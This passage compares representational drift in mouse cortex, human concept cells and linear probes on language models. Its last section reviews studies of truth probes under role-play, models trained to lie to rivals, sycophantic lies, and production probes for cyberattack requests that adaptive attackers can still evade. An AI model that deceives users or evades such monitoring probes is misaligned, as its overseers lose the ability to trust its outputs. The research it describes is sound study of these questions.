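Changes in the mice's behavior could also explain some of the drift. *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift* reports that changes in arousal and running can produce apparent drift in many brain areas, including some that do not respond reliably to the stimulus. Schoonover and colleagues argued that arousal would make responses fluctuate around an average, whereas the changes they saw accumulated. This argument is incomplete, because a mouse might grow steadily calmer over a month of having its head fixed. But a general change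 in arousal should affect responses to familiar and new odors alike. Mice might sniff differently at a new odor, which could explain why the two differed in the first group. In the second group, however, responses to odors the mice had smelled for 16 days drifted as fast as responses to new ones. Faulty tracking and changes in behavior probably contribute to the drift but are unlikely to explain most of it.

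### Relations among odors

Content could still lie in the relations among the patterns even if every pattern changes. Freeman's experiment could not test this. In three of the mice, Schoonover and colleagues could compare all eight odors on every test day. For each day they calculated the correlation between the responses to every pair of odors, then measured how much these correlations differed between days. The difference grew with time and approached the value they got by shuffling the odor labels, so the relations drifted as well.

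This is evidence against the idea that the brain area identifies odors by their relations to one another, but the researchers deliberately chose odors that were chemically very different, and a concept such as citrus depends on relations among similar odors. *Structure and flexibility in cortical representations of odour space* (Pashkovski, Iurilli and Brann, 2020) studied how mouse cortex might group distinct but related odors, such as lemon and orange. According to Schoonover and colleagues, it found that relations among very similar odors were alike across mice, while relations among dissimilar odors were not. If different mice share a structure, something beyond each animal's own history must maintain it, so it may also last longer within a single animal.

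Recordings from the olfactory bulb give some support for this. Zheng and colleagues examined responses to eight mixtures of the same two chemicals in different proportions. The patterns changed over nine days, but they stayed in nearly the same order along their main line of variation, from mixtures rich in one chemical to those rich in the other. Repeating the month-long cortical recordings with several citrus odors and several unrelated ones would show whether a grouping can persist while the patterns for its members drift. Introducing a new citrus odor would also test whether the grouping extends to new instances.

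### Reading a pattern that changes

Alternatively, the circuits receiving the patterns may change along with them. If these circuits use each new pattern as they used the old one, then on Millikan's approach the new pattern takes over the old one's content. An experimenter's fixed decoder would then fail even though the brain still used the activity accurately. Researchers who train probes on language models have a related problem when further training changes the model.

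Slow drift makes such an adjustment feasible. When patterns change by about a degree a day, a circuit that recognized an odor yesterday will usually recognize it today and can make a small correction. But something has to trigger the correction, and in the shock experiment the mice did not smell the shock odor in the recording apparatus between the first and second tests. Schoonover and colleagues suggested that the brain might make the correction by replaying earlier activity, but they did not test this.

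They also suggested that a more stable area might receive signals from both the bulb and the olfactory cortex and store long-term odor memories. Alternatively, the piriform cortex might not identify odors at all. The bulb also sends signals to several other areas, including part of the amygdala, which is involved in fear, so a mouse might avoid the shock odor without using the drifting patterns. The researchers did not suppress or alter the piriform cortex to see whether the mice became worse at avoiding the odor, so the study cannot rule this out, and the fourth test, whether later stages use the pattern, remains open.

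Schoonover and colleagues, citing Brette, also mentioned the possibility that the piriform cortex might combine odor identity with other variables that nobody measured. Someone who knew those variables could then still recover the odor. This would make the patterns less arbitrary than they look, but until someone identifies the variables, the idea is compatible with almost any recording. *Wider Than the Sky* instead treats the drift as evidence that the olfactory cortex has no fixed map of odors like the orderly maps in vision and hearing.

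### Parietal and visual cortex

Drift also occurs when animals perform a task. Driscoll and colleagues (2017) recorded from the posterior parietal cortex, an area involved in decisions and navigation, while mice ran through a virtual maze in which they had to remember which way to go. According to *Probing Cortical Activity During Head-Fixed Behavior*, the neurons' activity during these decisions was mostly stable within a day but reorganized over weeks. The lack of a task therefore cannot explain all drift. The amount of drift may still depend on which part of the task researchers examine, since *Differential stability of task variable representations in retrosplenial cortex* reports that some task variables have more stable patterns than others in another area involved in navigation.

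Drift in the primary visual cortex was more surprising, because neuroscientists had considered its responses fairly stable in adults. Deitch, Rubin and Ziv (2021) reported it in *Representational drift in the mouse visual cortex*. Washington University in St. Louis' *Neurons in visual cortex of the brain 'drift' over time* describes a study led by Ji Xia that also found drift there. Drift can depend on the stimulus. Morales and colleagues cite an experiment in which responses to moving stripes stayed stable for weeks while responses to natural movies changed considerably. A claim that an area's code is stable therefore needs to specify the stimuli.

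In *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex*, Peters, Hope and colleagues (2026) later tracked far more neurons, over 110,000 in four regions including visual and motor cortex, while mice ran through a figure-eight maze over 47 days. Neurons changed which places they responded to, yet the overall geometry of the activity mirrored the layout of the maze. Relations among patterns look more durable in this study than in the olfactory cortex, perhaps because places in a maze have a fixed arrangement that the brain can preserve, while unrelated odors do not.

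### What causes the drift

Whether drift has a purpose is unsettled. *Memory engram stability and flexibility* lists three proposals: that drift is a flaw the brain has to compensate for, that it allows continual learning, and that it marks memories with the time they formed. Schoonover and colleagues favored the continual learning proposal for the olfactory cortex. They compared this cortex to a "scratch pad" that learns quickly and overwrites what it has learned, so even the smells of the home cage would gradually alter the patterns for other odors. Freeman had explained the rabbits' changing maps similarly.

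Morales and colleagues built a model in which drift needs no new learning. Connections between neurons fluctuate by themselves, and the strength *J* of each one changes according to

d*J*/d*t* = ω(μ − *J*) + σ*J*ξ(*t*).

The first term pulls the connection back toward an average strength μ, at a speed set by ω. The second adds noise ξ(*t*), scaled by a constant σ and by *J* itself, so strong connections fluctuate more than weak ones. This produces drift of 1.3° per day, as in the mice. Whenever an odor is present, a separate learning rule adjusts connections according to the order in which neurons fire, pushing the pattern partway back toward its learned form. Daily exposure cut the drift rate from 1.1° to 0.58° per day, while exposure every eight days had little effect.

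The model matches the drift rates well, but individual responses changed more slowly than in the 2020 preprint:

| Interval | R² in the mice | R² in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Same day | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 8 days | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| 16 days | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| 24 days | 0.22 | 0.46 |
| 32 days | 0.08 | 0.35 |

Some of the gap may come from the two groups' different rules for choosing which responses to include. The match in drift rates shows that random changes in connections could cause the drift, but a model with adjustable settings can't show that they actually do. *Sensory experience steers representational drift in mouse visual cortex* suggests a way to test this. Purely random changes should make patterns drift in no particular direction, whereas changes due to experience should move them in a direction that reflects that experience. As its title indicates, the study found that experience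 plays a role.

Two other explanations start in the olfactory bulb. The rodent bulb gains new inhibitory cells throughout life. Chen and Padmanabhan simulated the effect in *Adult-neurogenesis allows for representational stability and flexibility in early olfactory system* by scrambling the connections of 10% of these cells each day. In the simulation, individual mitral cells changed their responses, but the main features of the bulb's overall pattern stayed the same. The cortical patterns drifted because each cortical cell received signals from a random selection of mitral cells. Repeated exposure reduced the drift by 26%, about half the reduction in the mice. The simulated drift was also several times faster than the real one, partly because the researchers chose a high rate of cell replacement to keep the computing time reasonable.

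The journal *eLife* called the evidence for this effect incomplete, because the model's mitral cells varied more than real ones. One reviewer added that, in several laboratories' recordings, mitral cells kept their odor preferences for days to months when the mice did not smell the test odors between sessions, the same conditions under which odor responses in the cortex drift.

Zheng and colleagues proposed instead that some of the cortex's drift may come from changes in the bulb's existing connections. In their model, each inhibitory cell connects to only some of the mitral cells, so when learning suppresses the activity that two odors share, it also disturbs activity specific to each. But the change in the bulb leveled off after about a week, while the cortical patterns kept changing for a month. Exposure also slowed drift in the cortex but apparently not in the bulb. Changes in the bulb's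 connections could therefore account for part of the early drift in the cortex, but something else would have to sustain the drift. It would help separate these explanations to prevent new cells from joining the bulb while recording from both areas in the same mice. Chen and Padmanabhan's model implies that the cortical drift would then slow.

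## Human neurons that respond to one person in many forms

Some human neurons are better candidates for units that encode a concept than the neurons recorded in mice. They respond to very different photographs of one person, to a drawing of that person and even to the person's written name, which looks nothing like a face. Neuroscientists call them concept cells. They lie in the medial temporal lobe, a region deep in the side of the brain that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala and is essential for remembering facts and events.

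### All seven photographs of Jennifer Aniston

Researchers can usually record from single human neurons only when a patient needs electrodes for medical reasons. For *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain* (2005), Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues recorded from eight patients whose epilepsy did not respond to drugs. Surgeons had implanted electrodes for seven to ten days to find where the seizures began, and fine wires at the electrode tips picked up the spikes of nearby neurons.

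Each patient first saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, including some that the researchers chose after interviewing the patient. Each picture appeared six times for one second. The researchers quickly identified the pictures that had evoked a response, then showed three to eight different views of each person or thing in them. They also showed written names in 18 of the 21 sessions.

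The researchers recorded 993 units, of which 343 were single neurons and the rest were small groups of neurons whose signals they could not separate. Of the 993 units, 132 responded strongly to at least one picture, and on average these responded to 2.8% of the pictures. To find units that responded to a person rather than to one photograph, the researchers used a score equal to the chance that a random picture of the person evokes more spikes than a random picture of anything else. For example, if three photographs of an actor evoke 5, 4 and 1 spikes and four other pictures evoke 2, 0, 0 and 0, the actor's photograph evokes more spikes in 11 of the 12 possible pairs, for a score of 0.92. The researchers called a unit invariant if its score was higher than the scores for 99 random sets of pictures. Fifty-one units were invariant, with a median score of 0.94. Thirty-eight of them responded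 to people, six to landmarks, five to kinds of animal and two to foods.

One hippocampal neuron responded to all seven photographs that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston on her own and was nearly silent otherwise. A neuron in another patient responded to photographs of Halle Berry, to a drawing of her and to the words "Halle Berry". It also responded to pictures of Berry dressed as Catwoman, but not to other pictures of Catwoman. Only eight of the 132 units responded to both a person and that person's name. Researchers later recorded neurons that respond to the spoken name too, as Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020) note in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*.

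These units clearly discriminate, and they extend to new instances better than the gerbils' patterns did. The experiment also avoids the main weakness of the gerbil experiments, where every rising tone called for the same movement. The patients pressed one key for any human face and another for anything else, so Aniston required the same response as every other person. The neurons also responded about 300 milliseconds after a picture appeared, while the key presses came after a full second. The neurons might still reflect an emotional reaction to a favorite actress, as Quian Quiroga and colleagues acknowledged, but only if almost nobody else in the set caused the same reaction.

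However, the Aniston neuron did not respond to photographs of her with Brad Pitt, which it should have done if it simply encoded her presence in the picture.

### What a hundred pictures can show

An adult can recognize tens of thousands of people, places and things, but researchers can show only about a hundred in a session. If a patient recognizes 20,000 things and a neuron responds to 200 of them, the chance that it responds to exactly one of 100 shown at random is 100 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹⁹, or 37%. If the neuron responds to only one of the 20,000, the chance that the researchers show it is 0.5%. Finding a neuron that responds to one picture in a hundred is therefore much less surprising if it would also respond to many things that nobody tested. Researchers who name a language model's features after their strongest inputs face a similar problem.

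Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, turned this reasoning into an estimate. Let *a* be the fraction of all recognizable things that a neuron responds to. If every value of *a* is equally likely beforehand and the neuron responds to *r* of *n* pictures, the probability density of *a* is

*f*(*a*) = (*n* + 1) × C(*n*, *r*) × *a*ʳ(1 − *a*)ⁿ⁻ʳ.

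If a neuron responds to one of 100 pictures, this curve peaks at 1%, but values from about 0.2% to 5% remain plausible. Out of 20,000 things, the neuron could therefore respond to anywhere from about 50 to 1,000. Because one neuron provides so little information, Waydo and colleagues pooled the neurons within each session and averaged the results over 34 sessions with 1,425 units in total.

The best estimate was 0.54%. At that rate, each neuron in someone who recognizes 10,000 to 30,000 things would respond to about 50 to 150 of them. With roughly a billion neurons in the region, about 5 million would respond to each thing. The estimate could be too high, because the electrodes miss silent neurons and the pictures showed things the patients knew well. It could be too low if some of the recorded neurons do not take part in recognizing things.

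With *a* at 0.54%, the model also predicted about 16 responsive units in a typical session, but the real sessions averaged eight. Those eight responded to nearly as many pictures as the model predicted for 16. This suggests that neurons differ a lot in how many pictures they respond to, whereas the model assumed that they all share one value of *a*.

Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, confirmed this with later data from the same kind of experiment. Assuming that every unit responds to the same fraction of things fitted the data very badly. In the hippocampus, a good fit required two groups, with 7% of units responding to 2.6% of things and 93% responding to only 0.1%. Out of 20,000 things, a unit in the first group would respond to 520 and a unit in the second to 20. Under this model, if 97 pictures are shown, about 85% of the units that respond to exactly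 one picture belong to the second group, so the typical "one-person" unit would respond to about 20 things.

Even that may overstate how many concepts the unit encodes, because one picture can bring several to mind. Magyar and Collins give the relation as

fraction of things that evoke a response = (concepts active at once × concepts per cell) / total concepts.

If each picture activates ten of 20,000 concepts, a cell that responds to 0.1% of pictures encodes only two concepts. The Aniston neuron later responded to Lisa Kudrow, who starred with Aniston in a television series. The neuron might encode Kudrow too, or the series, or a memory of an episode. It might also encode only Aniston and respond because Kudrow reminded the patient of her.

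Whether the untested things have anything in common therefore matters more than how many there are. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Feature-based encoding of face identity by single neurons*, found that the common feature is sometimes appearance. They showed 12 patients 500 photographs of 50 celebrities and found 155 neurons that responded more to some celebrities than others. Of these, 53 responded to one person and 102 to several. They then used an artificial network trained on faces to arrange the photographs by visual similarity. For 42 of the 102 neurons, the celebrities that evoked a response all lay in one region of this arrangement. The arrangement also predicted how such neurons responded to new faces.

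A neuron of this kind could look like a concept cell for one actress if no similar-looking person appeared in the set. However, the main statistical threshold for selecting neurons was lenient enough that about 79 of the 1,577 would pass by chance, so some of the 155 may not respond to identity at all. Shared appearance also can't explain a response to a written name. Among 62 neurons that Cao and colleagues sorted by both appearance and conceptual association, six followed association alone and 21 followed both.

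### A relative at the Eiffel Tower

Associations can form while researchers are recording. In *Rapid Encoding of New Memories by Individual Neurons in the Human Brain*, Ison, Quian Quiroga and Fried (2015) looked for neurons that responded to a person but not to a landmark, or the reverse. They then made a composite picture of the person at the landmark, and the patient learned who had been where. Most patients needed only two or three trials.

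One hippocampal neuron responded to a member of the patient's family but not to the Eiffel Tower. After the patient had seen the relative at the tower once, the neuron began to respond to the tower alone:

| Picture | Spikes per second before learning | Spikes per second after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Relative | 13.1 | 9.4 |
| Eiffel Tower | 3.6 | 7.6 |
| Relative at the Eiffel Tower | not shown | 7.8 |
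| Other landmarks | 5.3 | 3.8 |

Of 51 units that responded to a picture before learning, 21 changed in this way. The researchers had picked each partner picture because the unit did not respond to it, so chance alone would produce some later increase. But responses to the other pictures did not rise as much, and the increase was more abrupt when the researchers aligned the trials to the moment each patient learned the pair.

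The simplest interpretation may be that the neuron still encodes the relative, and the tower now reminds the patient of that person. The tasks encouraged this association, because in one of them the patients saw each landmark and had to name the person who had been there. The neuron still responds to the relative, so it has not simply switched to the tower. It also shows no sign of encoding the combination, since the composite evoked about the same activity as the tower alone.

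Being reminded of someone should take extra time, and the response to the partner picture did start later in eight of the 21 units. The researchers found no significant delay in the other 13 and concluded that these units had come to respond to the partner directly. But with so few trials, failing to detect a delay is weak evidence that there was none. A better test would be to show the relative at a second landmark. A neuron should start responding to that landmark too if it encodes the relative, but not if it encodes the visit to the Eiffel Tower.

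As in Freeman's rabbits, learning changed which stimuli evoked the activity. From the activity of the 21 units, a classifier could tell the two pictures in a pair apart 72% of the time before learning, but only 56% afterwards. The units' activity had become a worse guide to who or what was in the picture, though it may have reflected whom the patient was thinking about. Nobody knows whether the new responses last, because the researchers could not follow the same neurons for days.

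Learning who was at a landmark links two things the patient already knows. Learning a new category is closer to what the gerbils did. In *The Emergence of Concept Cells in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, a 2026 conference poster, patients learned over several days to sort cartoon monsters into two families and could then sort monsters they had not seen before. Preliminary results suggest that neurons that respond selectively to one family appear early in learning.

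### Two stories about the same person

A unit that encodes a person should respond similarly whatever that person is doing. In *Lack of context modulation in human single neuron responses* (2025), Rey, Panagiotaropoulos and colleagues had nine patients learn two stories about each of two people or places. In one story, the patient visits the Iguazu Falls at Christmas and meets Jackie Chan. Of 737 units, 33 distinguished the two people or places, and 32 of those responded similarly in both stories. A decoder that used all the units in a session identified the person or place 84% of the time but the story only 46% of the time, where guessing would give 50% for each.

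Both stories used the same photograph, which could explain the similar responses, but the patients later retold the stories without seeing it. Of the 22 units the researchers could examine during the retelling, 16 still distinguished the people or places, and none distinguished the stories. The neurons' activity typically rose before the patient said the name. The decoder's failure to identify the story is less informative, because an average session had only about 35 units.

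*Distinct neuronal populations in the human brain combine content and context* (Bausch, Niediek and colleagues, 2026) varied the question instead of the story. Sixteen patients compared pairs of pictures after a prompt such as "Bigger?" or "Like better?". Of 3,109 neurons, 597 distinguished the pictures, and the question had no significant effect on 524 of them. The strict statistical threshold makes such an effect easy to miss, so the decoding result is more convincing than this count. A decoder trained on neurons pooled across sessions identified the picture 99.5% of the time under questions it had not been trained on, compared with 25% for guessing. A fixed decoder of this kind failed after a month in the mice.

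However, Kolibius, Roux and colleagues (2023), in *Hippocampal neurons code individual episodic memories in humans*, recorded from 30 people and reported hippocampal neurons that respond to one particular episode rather than to any single element of it, such as a concept. Rey and colleagues replied that it is unclear how reliable these responses are over time, because the participants had learned each episode in a single trial. Bausch and colleagues also found 50 neurons that responded to a specific combination of picture and question, when chance would produce about three. Context-dependent and context-independent neurons probably both exist, with context-independent ones more common among those that respond to pictures.

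These studies changed the story or the question within a session but not the room, and they provide little evidence about longer periods. Bausch and colleagues tested their patients about five hours after choosing the pictures. The third test requires a pattern to survive irrelevant changes. Concept cells pass it for some changes of context, but they have not yet been shown to pass it over a month.

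### A temple taken for an opera house

One of the 2005 recordings is also relevant to the fifth test, whether a pattern can be wrong. A patient who saw photographs of the Sydney Opera House and a Baha'i temple identified both buildings as the Opera House. A unit in the patient's hippocampus responded to both buildings and to the words "Sydney Opera", but not to "Eiffel Tower". If the unit encoded the Opera House, its response to the temple was the same error the patient made.

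None of the animal recordings contains such a clear candidate for an error. When Doucette and Restrepo's mice licked at the wrong odor, the activity of cells in the olfactory bulb mostly matched the odor that was present, whereas the human unit's activity matched what the patient thought the building was.

The two buildings presumably look somewhat alike, since the patient confused them, and the unit may have responded to their shared shape. The response to the words counts against this, but the recording may have combined several neurons, one responding to the shape and another to the words. The content might also be *Opera House or temple*, in which case there was no error. Researchers could test this by telling the patient what the temple really is. If the response to the temple then faded while the response to the Opera House and its name remained, the earlier response would look much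 more like a mistake. Ison and colleagues' results suggest such a change could happen within a single session.

### Evidence that the brain uses these neurons

Quian Quiroga and colleagues noted that people who lose parts of the medial temporal lobe on both sides generally still perceive pictures normally. The brain therefore doesn't seem to need concept cells to see what is in a photograph, and they are more likely used for memory. On Millikan's approach, the consumer of their activity would then be the process that stores or retrieves memories.

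Two findings fit this role. *Concept and location neurons in the human brain* (Mackay, Reber and colleagues, 2024) reports that concept cells fired more while patients were learning where an item belonged if the patients later remembered it. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) found that after patients learned a story, neurons for the concepts in it became active together again during deep sleep, though not in the order of the story. Greater alertness could explain the first result, since it might both increase firing and improve memory.

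Bausch and colleagues came closer to showing an effect on other neurons. They recorded from picture-selective neurons in the entorhinal cortex, which supplies much of the hippocampus's input, and from question-selective neurons in the hippocampus. During and after the experiment, but not before it, the entorhinal neurons tended to fire about 40 milliseconds before the hippocampal ones. This could mean the task strengthened a connection between them, although a third group of neurons might drive both. The evidence comes from six sessions with four patients, and the effect was significant in only three sessions, from two of the patients.

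No one has yet shown that changing the activity of concept cells changes what a person remembers or decides. The University of Bonn (2026), where Bausch's group works, describes disrupting the interaction between the two groups of neurons as an important next step. Electrical stimulation would be imprecise because a current affects all the neurons near the electrode. If 0.54% of neurons respond to a given person and they are scattered through the region, a current that reaches 1,000 neurons would reach only about five of them. A change in memory would then show that memory depends on that tissue, but not that the brain uses those five neurons to represent that person.

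## Probes that read labels off language models

Researchers can record and change every unit in a language model, whereas those who study concept cells can record only a tiny sample of the neurons in the region and cannot switch chosen cells on or off. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a series of layers. After each layer, every token has its own activity pattern, a list of activations that is often thousands of numbers long. The unit to which researchers most often attribute content is a direction in the space of these lists.

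To find a direction for some label, they usually train a linear probe. The probe multiplies each activation *x*ᵢ by a weight *w*ᵢ, adds the results and a constant *b*, and converts the total into a probability:

*p* = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where *z* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*.

Suppose a true statement produces the activations (2, 1), and the probe's weights so far are (1, −1), with *b* = 0. Then *z* = 1 and *p* = 0.73, but the correct label is 1. Training multiplies the error, 0.27, by each activation and by a step size, here 0.5, and adds the result to the matching weight. The weights become (1.27, −0.87) and *b* becomes 0.13, which raises *p* for this statement to 0.86. After many such corrections on true and false statements, researchers test the probe on new ones. The language model's own weights stay the same.

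### Labels that a probe can memorize

Because the probe is trained, a high score may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the language model learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this risk with ELMo, an early language model. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from ELMo's activations, choosing among 45 tags. They also gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, the same one wherever the word appeared, and trained the same kinds of probe to predict these tags. ELMo could not have learned the random tags, so a probe could get them right only by memorizing them word by word. Hewitt and Liang defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

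| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes do equally well on real tags, but the nonlinear probe's result is much weaker evidence about ELMo because that probe could learn almost any tags.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the control task is unlike real language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is just to memorize each word's tag. Selectivity is still used, and the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) takes high selectivity to show that a representation "genuinely encodes" the property. That claim is too strong, because in the imagined mouse experiment the labels "odor A" and "reward" were identical before the reversal, so the two decoders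 would have had the same selectivity.

A control task can rule out only the explanation it was designed to rule out. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) might have succeeded just by detecting each state's position in the chain of reasoning. To test this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among states from the same position, and all 50 real probes they checked beat the controls.

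### Properties the task does not need

A property may be available in a network's activity but play no part in what the network does. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the task, both main verbs in every pair were in the past tense, so tense could not help with the judgment. They then probed the networks for tense, using sentences in both tenses. For one type of network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 82.9% when the network was trained on the same amount of ordinary data and 50% for guessing.

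Much of this information came from word representations already trained on a different task. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random word representations instead, accuracy fell to about 63%, but it was still nearly the same whether or not tense was useful for the task. In an artificial task, they randomly inserted the letter *c*, which had no bearing on the answer, into half the strings. A probe still detected the letter well above chance, though less well in smaller networks.

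These results show that a pattern can pass the first test for encoding but fail the fourth. It can distinguish past from present even if no later stage uses the difference.

### "Black or white" and "mine or theirs"

Researchers studying a network trained on the board game Othello first probed it for the wrong label. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained the network on the move lists of 20 million random games, without giving it a board or the rules. It learned to predict legal next moves with an error rate of 0.01%. Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, while nonlinear probes were wrong on as few as 1.7%. The researchers concluded that the network represents the board nonlinearly.

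Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, trained a linear probe to label each disc as "mine" (belonging to the player about to move) or "yours" (belonging to the opponent) instead of black or white. It was right on 99.6% of squares, compared with about 75% for a linear probe using the black and white labels.

The first label made the representation look complicated because a disc's color depends on the product of two values. Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black whenever *m* × *t* = 1. A nonlinear probe can compute this product, but a linear probe can only add multiples of *m* and *t*. The 75% is also about what a linear probe would score if it could recognize empty squares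 but only guess the color of discs. About 53% of squares are empty, and guessing right on half of the rest gives 76%.

A researcher who thought the "mine" direction stood for black would see its activity for a given disc reverse after every move, although the disc had not changed color. The researcher might then conclude, much as Freeman did about the rabbits' maps, that the pattern does not track the disc. But it tracks very well whether the disc belongs to the current player, so a pattern that seems unstable under one label may be stable under another that nobody has tried.

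### Factual answers that become "non-factual"

The main recent study of changing representations, *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026), mostly used Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. The researchers wrote yes-or-no questions, appended either "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer, and recorded activations at that word. They trained a linear probe on general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, to label answers as factual or non-factual.

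The researchers summarized the probe's results as a margin, which is the sum, over all questions, of the probe's score for the factual answer minus its score for the non-factual one. If "No" is factual and scores 3 while "Yes" scores −2, the question adds 5 to the margin. If "No" later scores −1 and "Yes" scores 2, it adds −3. A negative margin means the readout has reversed overall.

In the first test, a user announced that it was opposite day and asked for the opposite of every real answer, and two examples followed. By the end, the probe's margin for new science questions was negative. A similar probe for ethical and unethical answers also reversed. Both probably reversed because they had learned something like "the answer that is right to give here", which matches the factual or ethical answer in ordinary use.

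Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained the factuality probe on questions asked both with and without the opposite-day exchange. This separates the factual answer from the expected one, as reversing the rule separated odor from reward in the imagined mouse experiment. They then applied the probe at successive points in two longer conversations, one in which the model discusses its own consciousness and another in which it describes the spiritual power of chakras and finally calls itself a god.

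The margin for questions about each conversation's topic again became negative, while the margin for general questions stayed roughly the same. The model's own answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | Correct answers with no conversation | Correct answers after it |
|---|---|---|
| General facts (both conversations) | 99.0% | 95.0% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |

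The general questions are a control, like the familiar odors that the mice smelled in the same sessions as new ones. If the probe failed only because the conversations were long, it should have failed on the general questions too. The consciousness questions are weaker evidence, because the answer treated as "correct" is the model's denial that it has experiences, which is open to dispute. The chakra questions mostly avoid this problem.

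The reversal appeared in every layer from the first one where factuality could be decoded. It was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version hardly changed. Lampinen and colleagues also found the opposite-day reversal in Qwen3 14B, which comes from a different developer. They could not test the longer conversations on Qwen3 because it answered the consciousness questions at about chance level even with no conversation beforehand.

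### Why the readout reverses

The researchers compared several explanations for the reversal. Other authors or models had written the original conversations, but the margin reversed in much the same way when Gemma itself took part in the consciousness conversation, so unfamiliar text is an unlikely cause. Exposure to strange ideas alone is also unlikely to explain it. The margin for related questions hardly moved after the model wrote a story about a civilization inside the sun. It moved somewhat more after a story about a conscious language model, but much less than after the conversations.

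The model's role mattered more. In a scripted argument between two language models, one claimed to be conscious and the other denied it. The margin swung back and forth as Gemma switched sides. Adding a final exchange in which the model criticized its earlier replies in the chakra conversation moved the margin substantially back toward the factual answers, but did not make it positive again. Lampinen and colleagues concluded that the results fit role-play better than a lasting change in what the model "believes".

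The label "true according to the character now speaking" would fit these findings. Someone playing opposite day and the author of a story both say false things without believing them, but the self-proclaimed god asserts them sincerely. If this label is right, the direction may be as stable as the "mine" direction in Othello, and only the researchers' label for it was wrong. But this label was chosen after the results were known, so it needs a new test, and a later study provides something close to one.

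In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical characters, including Charles Darwin. They used a truth probe to score claims that the character would have accepted but that are now known to be false, such as that an invisible "aether" transmits light. With written instructions, the model took on the character's identity in every test, but the probe's scores for these claims rose only slightly and stayed close to those for other falsehoods. If the probe's direction represented what the character holds true, the scores should have risen much further.

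The two studies may not conflict, because they used different models and probes. In the chakra conversation, the model had also already made many claims about chakras before the researchers asked about them, while Sturgeon and colleagues gave the model a description of the character or facts about their life. Testing a long conversation in which "Darwin" has already defended the aether would help show whether earlier assertions cause the reversal.

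A model may also retain information about the truth when a probe's score reverses. Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, extracted one factuality direction from a model instructed to lie and another from the same model instructed to be honest. The two directions rotated away from each other across layers. A probe fitted to the honest direction could therefore fail on lies even if another direction still separated true statements from false ones.

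### Probes outside their training data

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, carried out almost the same reversal as in the imagined mouse experiment. In a game, the prompt gives the model a secret number, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model must tell allies the true number and rivals the other one. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it gave a false answer to every rival in the test.

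With allies, the true number and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on allies could be reading either one. Jayabahu measured success with the AUROC, the chance that a random case with the label scores higher than a random case without it. Quian Quiroga and colleagues scored concept cells the same way. Guessing gives 0.5 and a complete reversal gives 0. On rival trials, this probe's AUROC was 0.006 for the true number, and so 0.994 for the required answer. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 for the true number on the same activations. Somebody who thought of the first probe as a truth probe might have wrongly concluded from its score that the model had erased or hidden the truth.

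That second probe had about twice as many training examples as the first, and it may have been reading a copy of the number left over from the prompt. Still, the truth was clearly available when the first probe reversed.

Retraining a probe for each condition hid a real change in the mouse example, but it can also create a misleading appearance of change. Jayabahu tested Llama 3.1 8B under 14 system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation, and trained a new probe on ally trials under each. On rival trials, the AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as though some prompts had reversed the representation. With one fixed probe, they ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000.

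Other recent probes generalize well to some settings and fail in others. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained truth probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fictional worlds and ethical judgments. A probe trained on any one kind worked well on the others, which is good evidence that the probes detect something more general than a topic. But they scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic lies, in which the model drops its original answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. They did equally badly when the prompt called for dishonest statements, where a true statement counted as the lie because it broke the instruction.

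Training one probe on all of these cases restored high scores. Ying and colleagues inferred that the model has both general and specialized truth directions, and that a probe trained on one kind of statement picks up a mixture of the two. A broad probe may still fail on a kind of lie that its training data lacked. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found a similar limitation in probes for a model's uncertainty, which worked well on data like their training data but largely failed on other data. On that other data, a simple measure based on the model's output probabilities usually did at least as well.

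Google DeepMind has nonetheless found probes reliable enough to use in its products. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones, partly because averaging over thousands of tokens can hide a short harmful passage. Probes that responded to the highest-scoring tokens or short stretches of text did better. The best probes were about as accurate as a separate language model doing the same job and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. They remained vulnerable to attackers who kept adapting their prompts.

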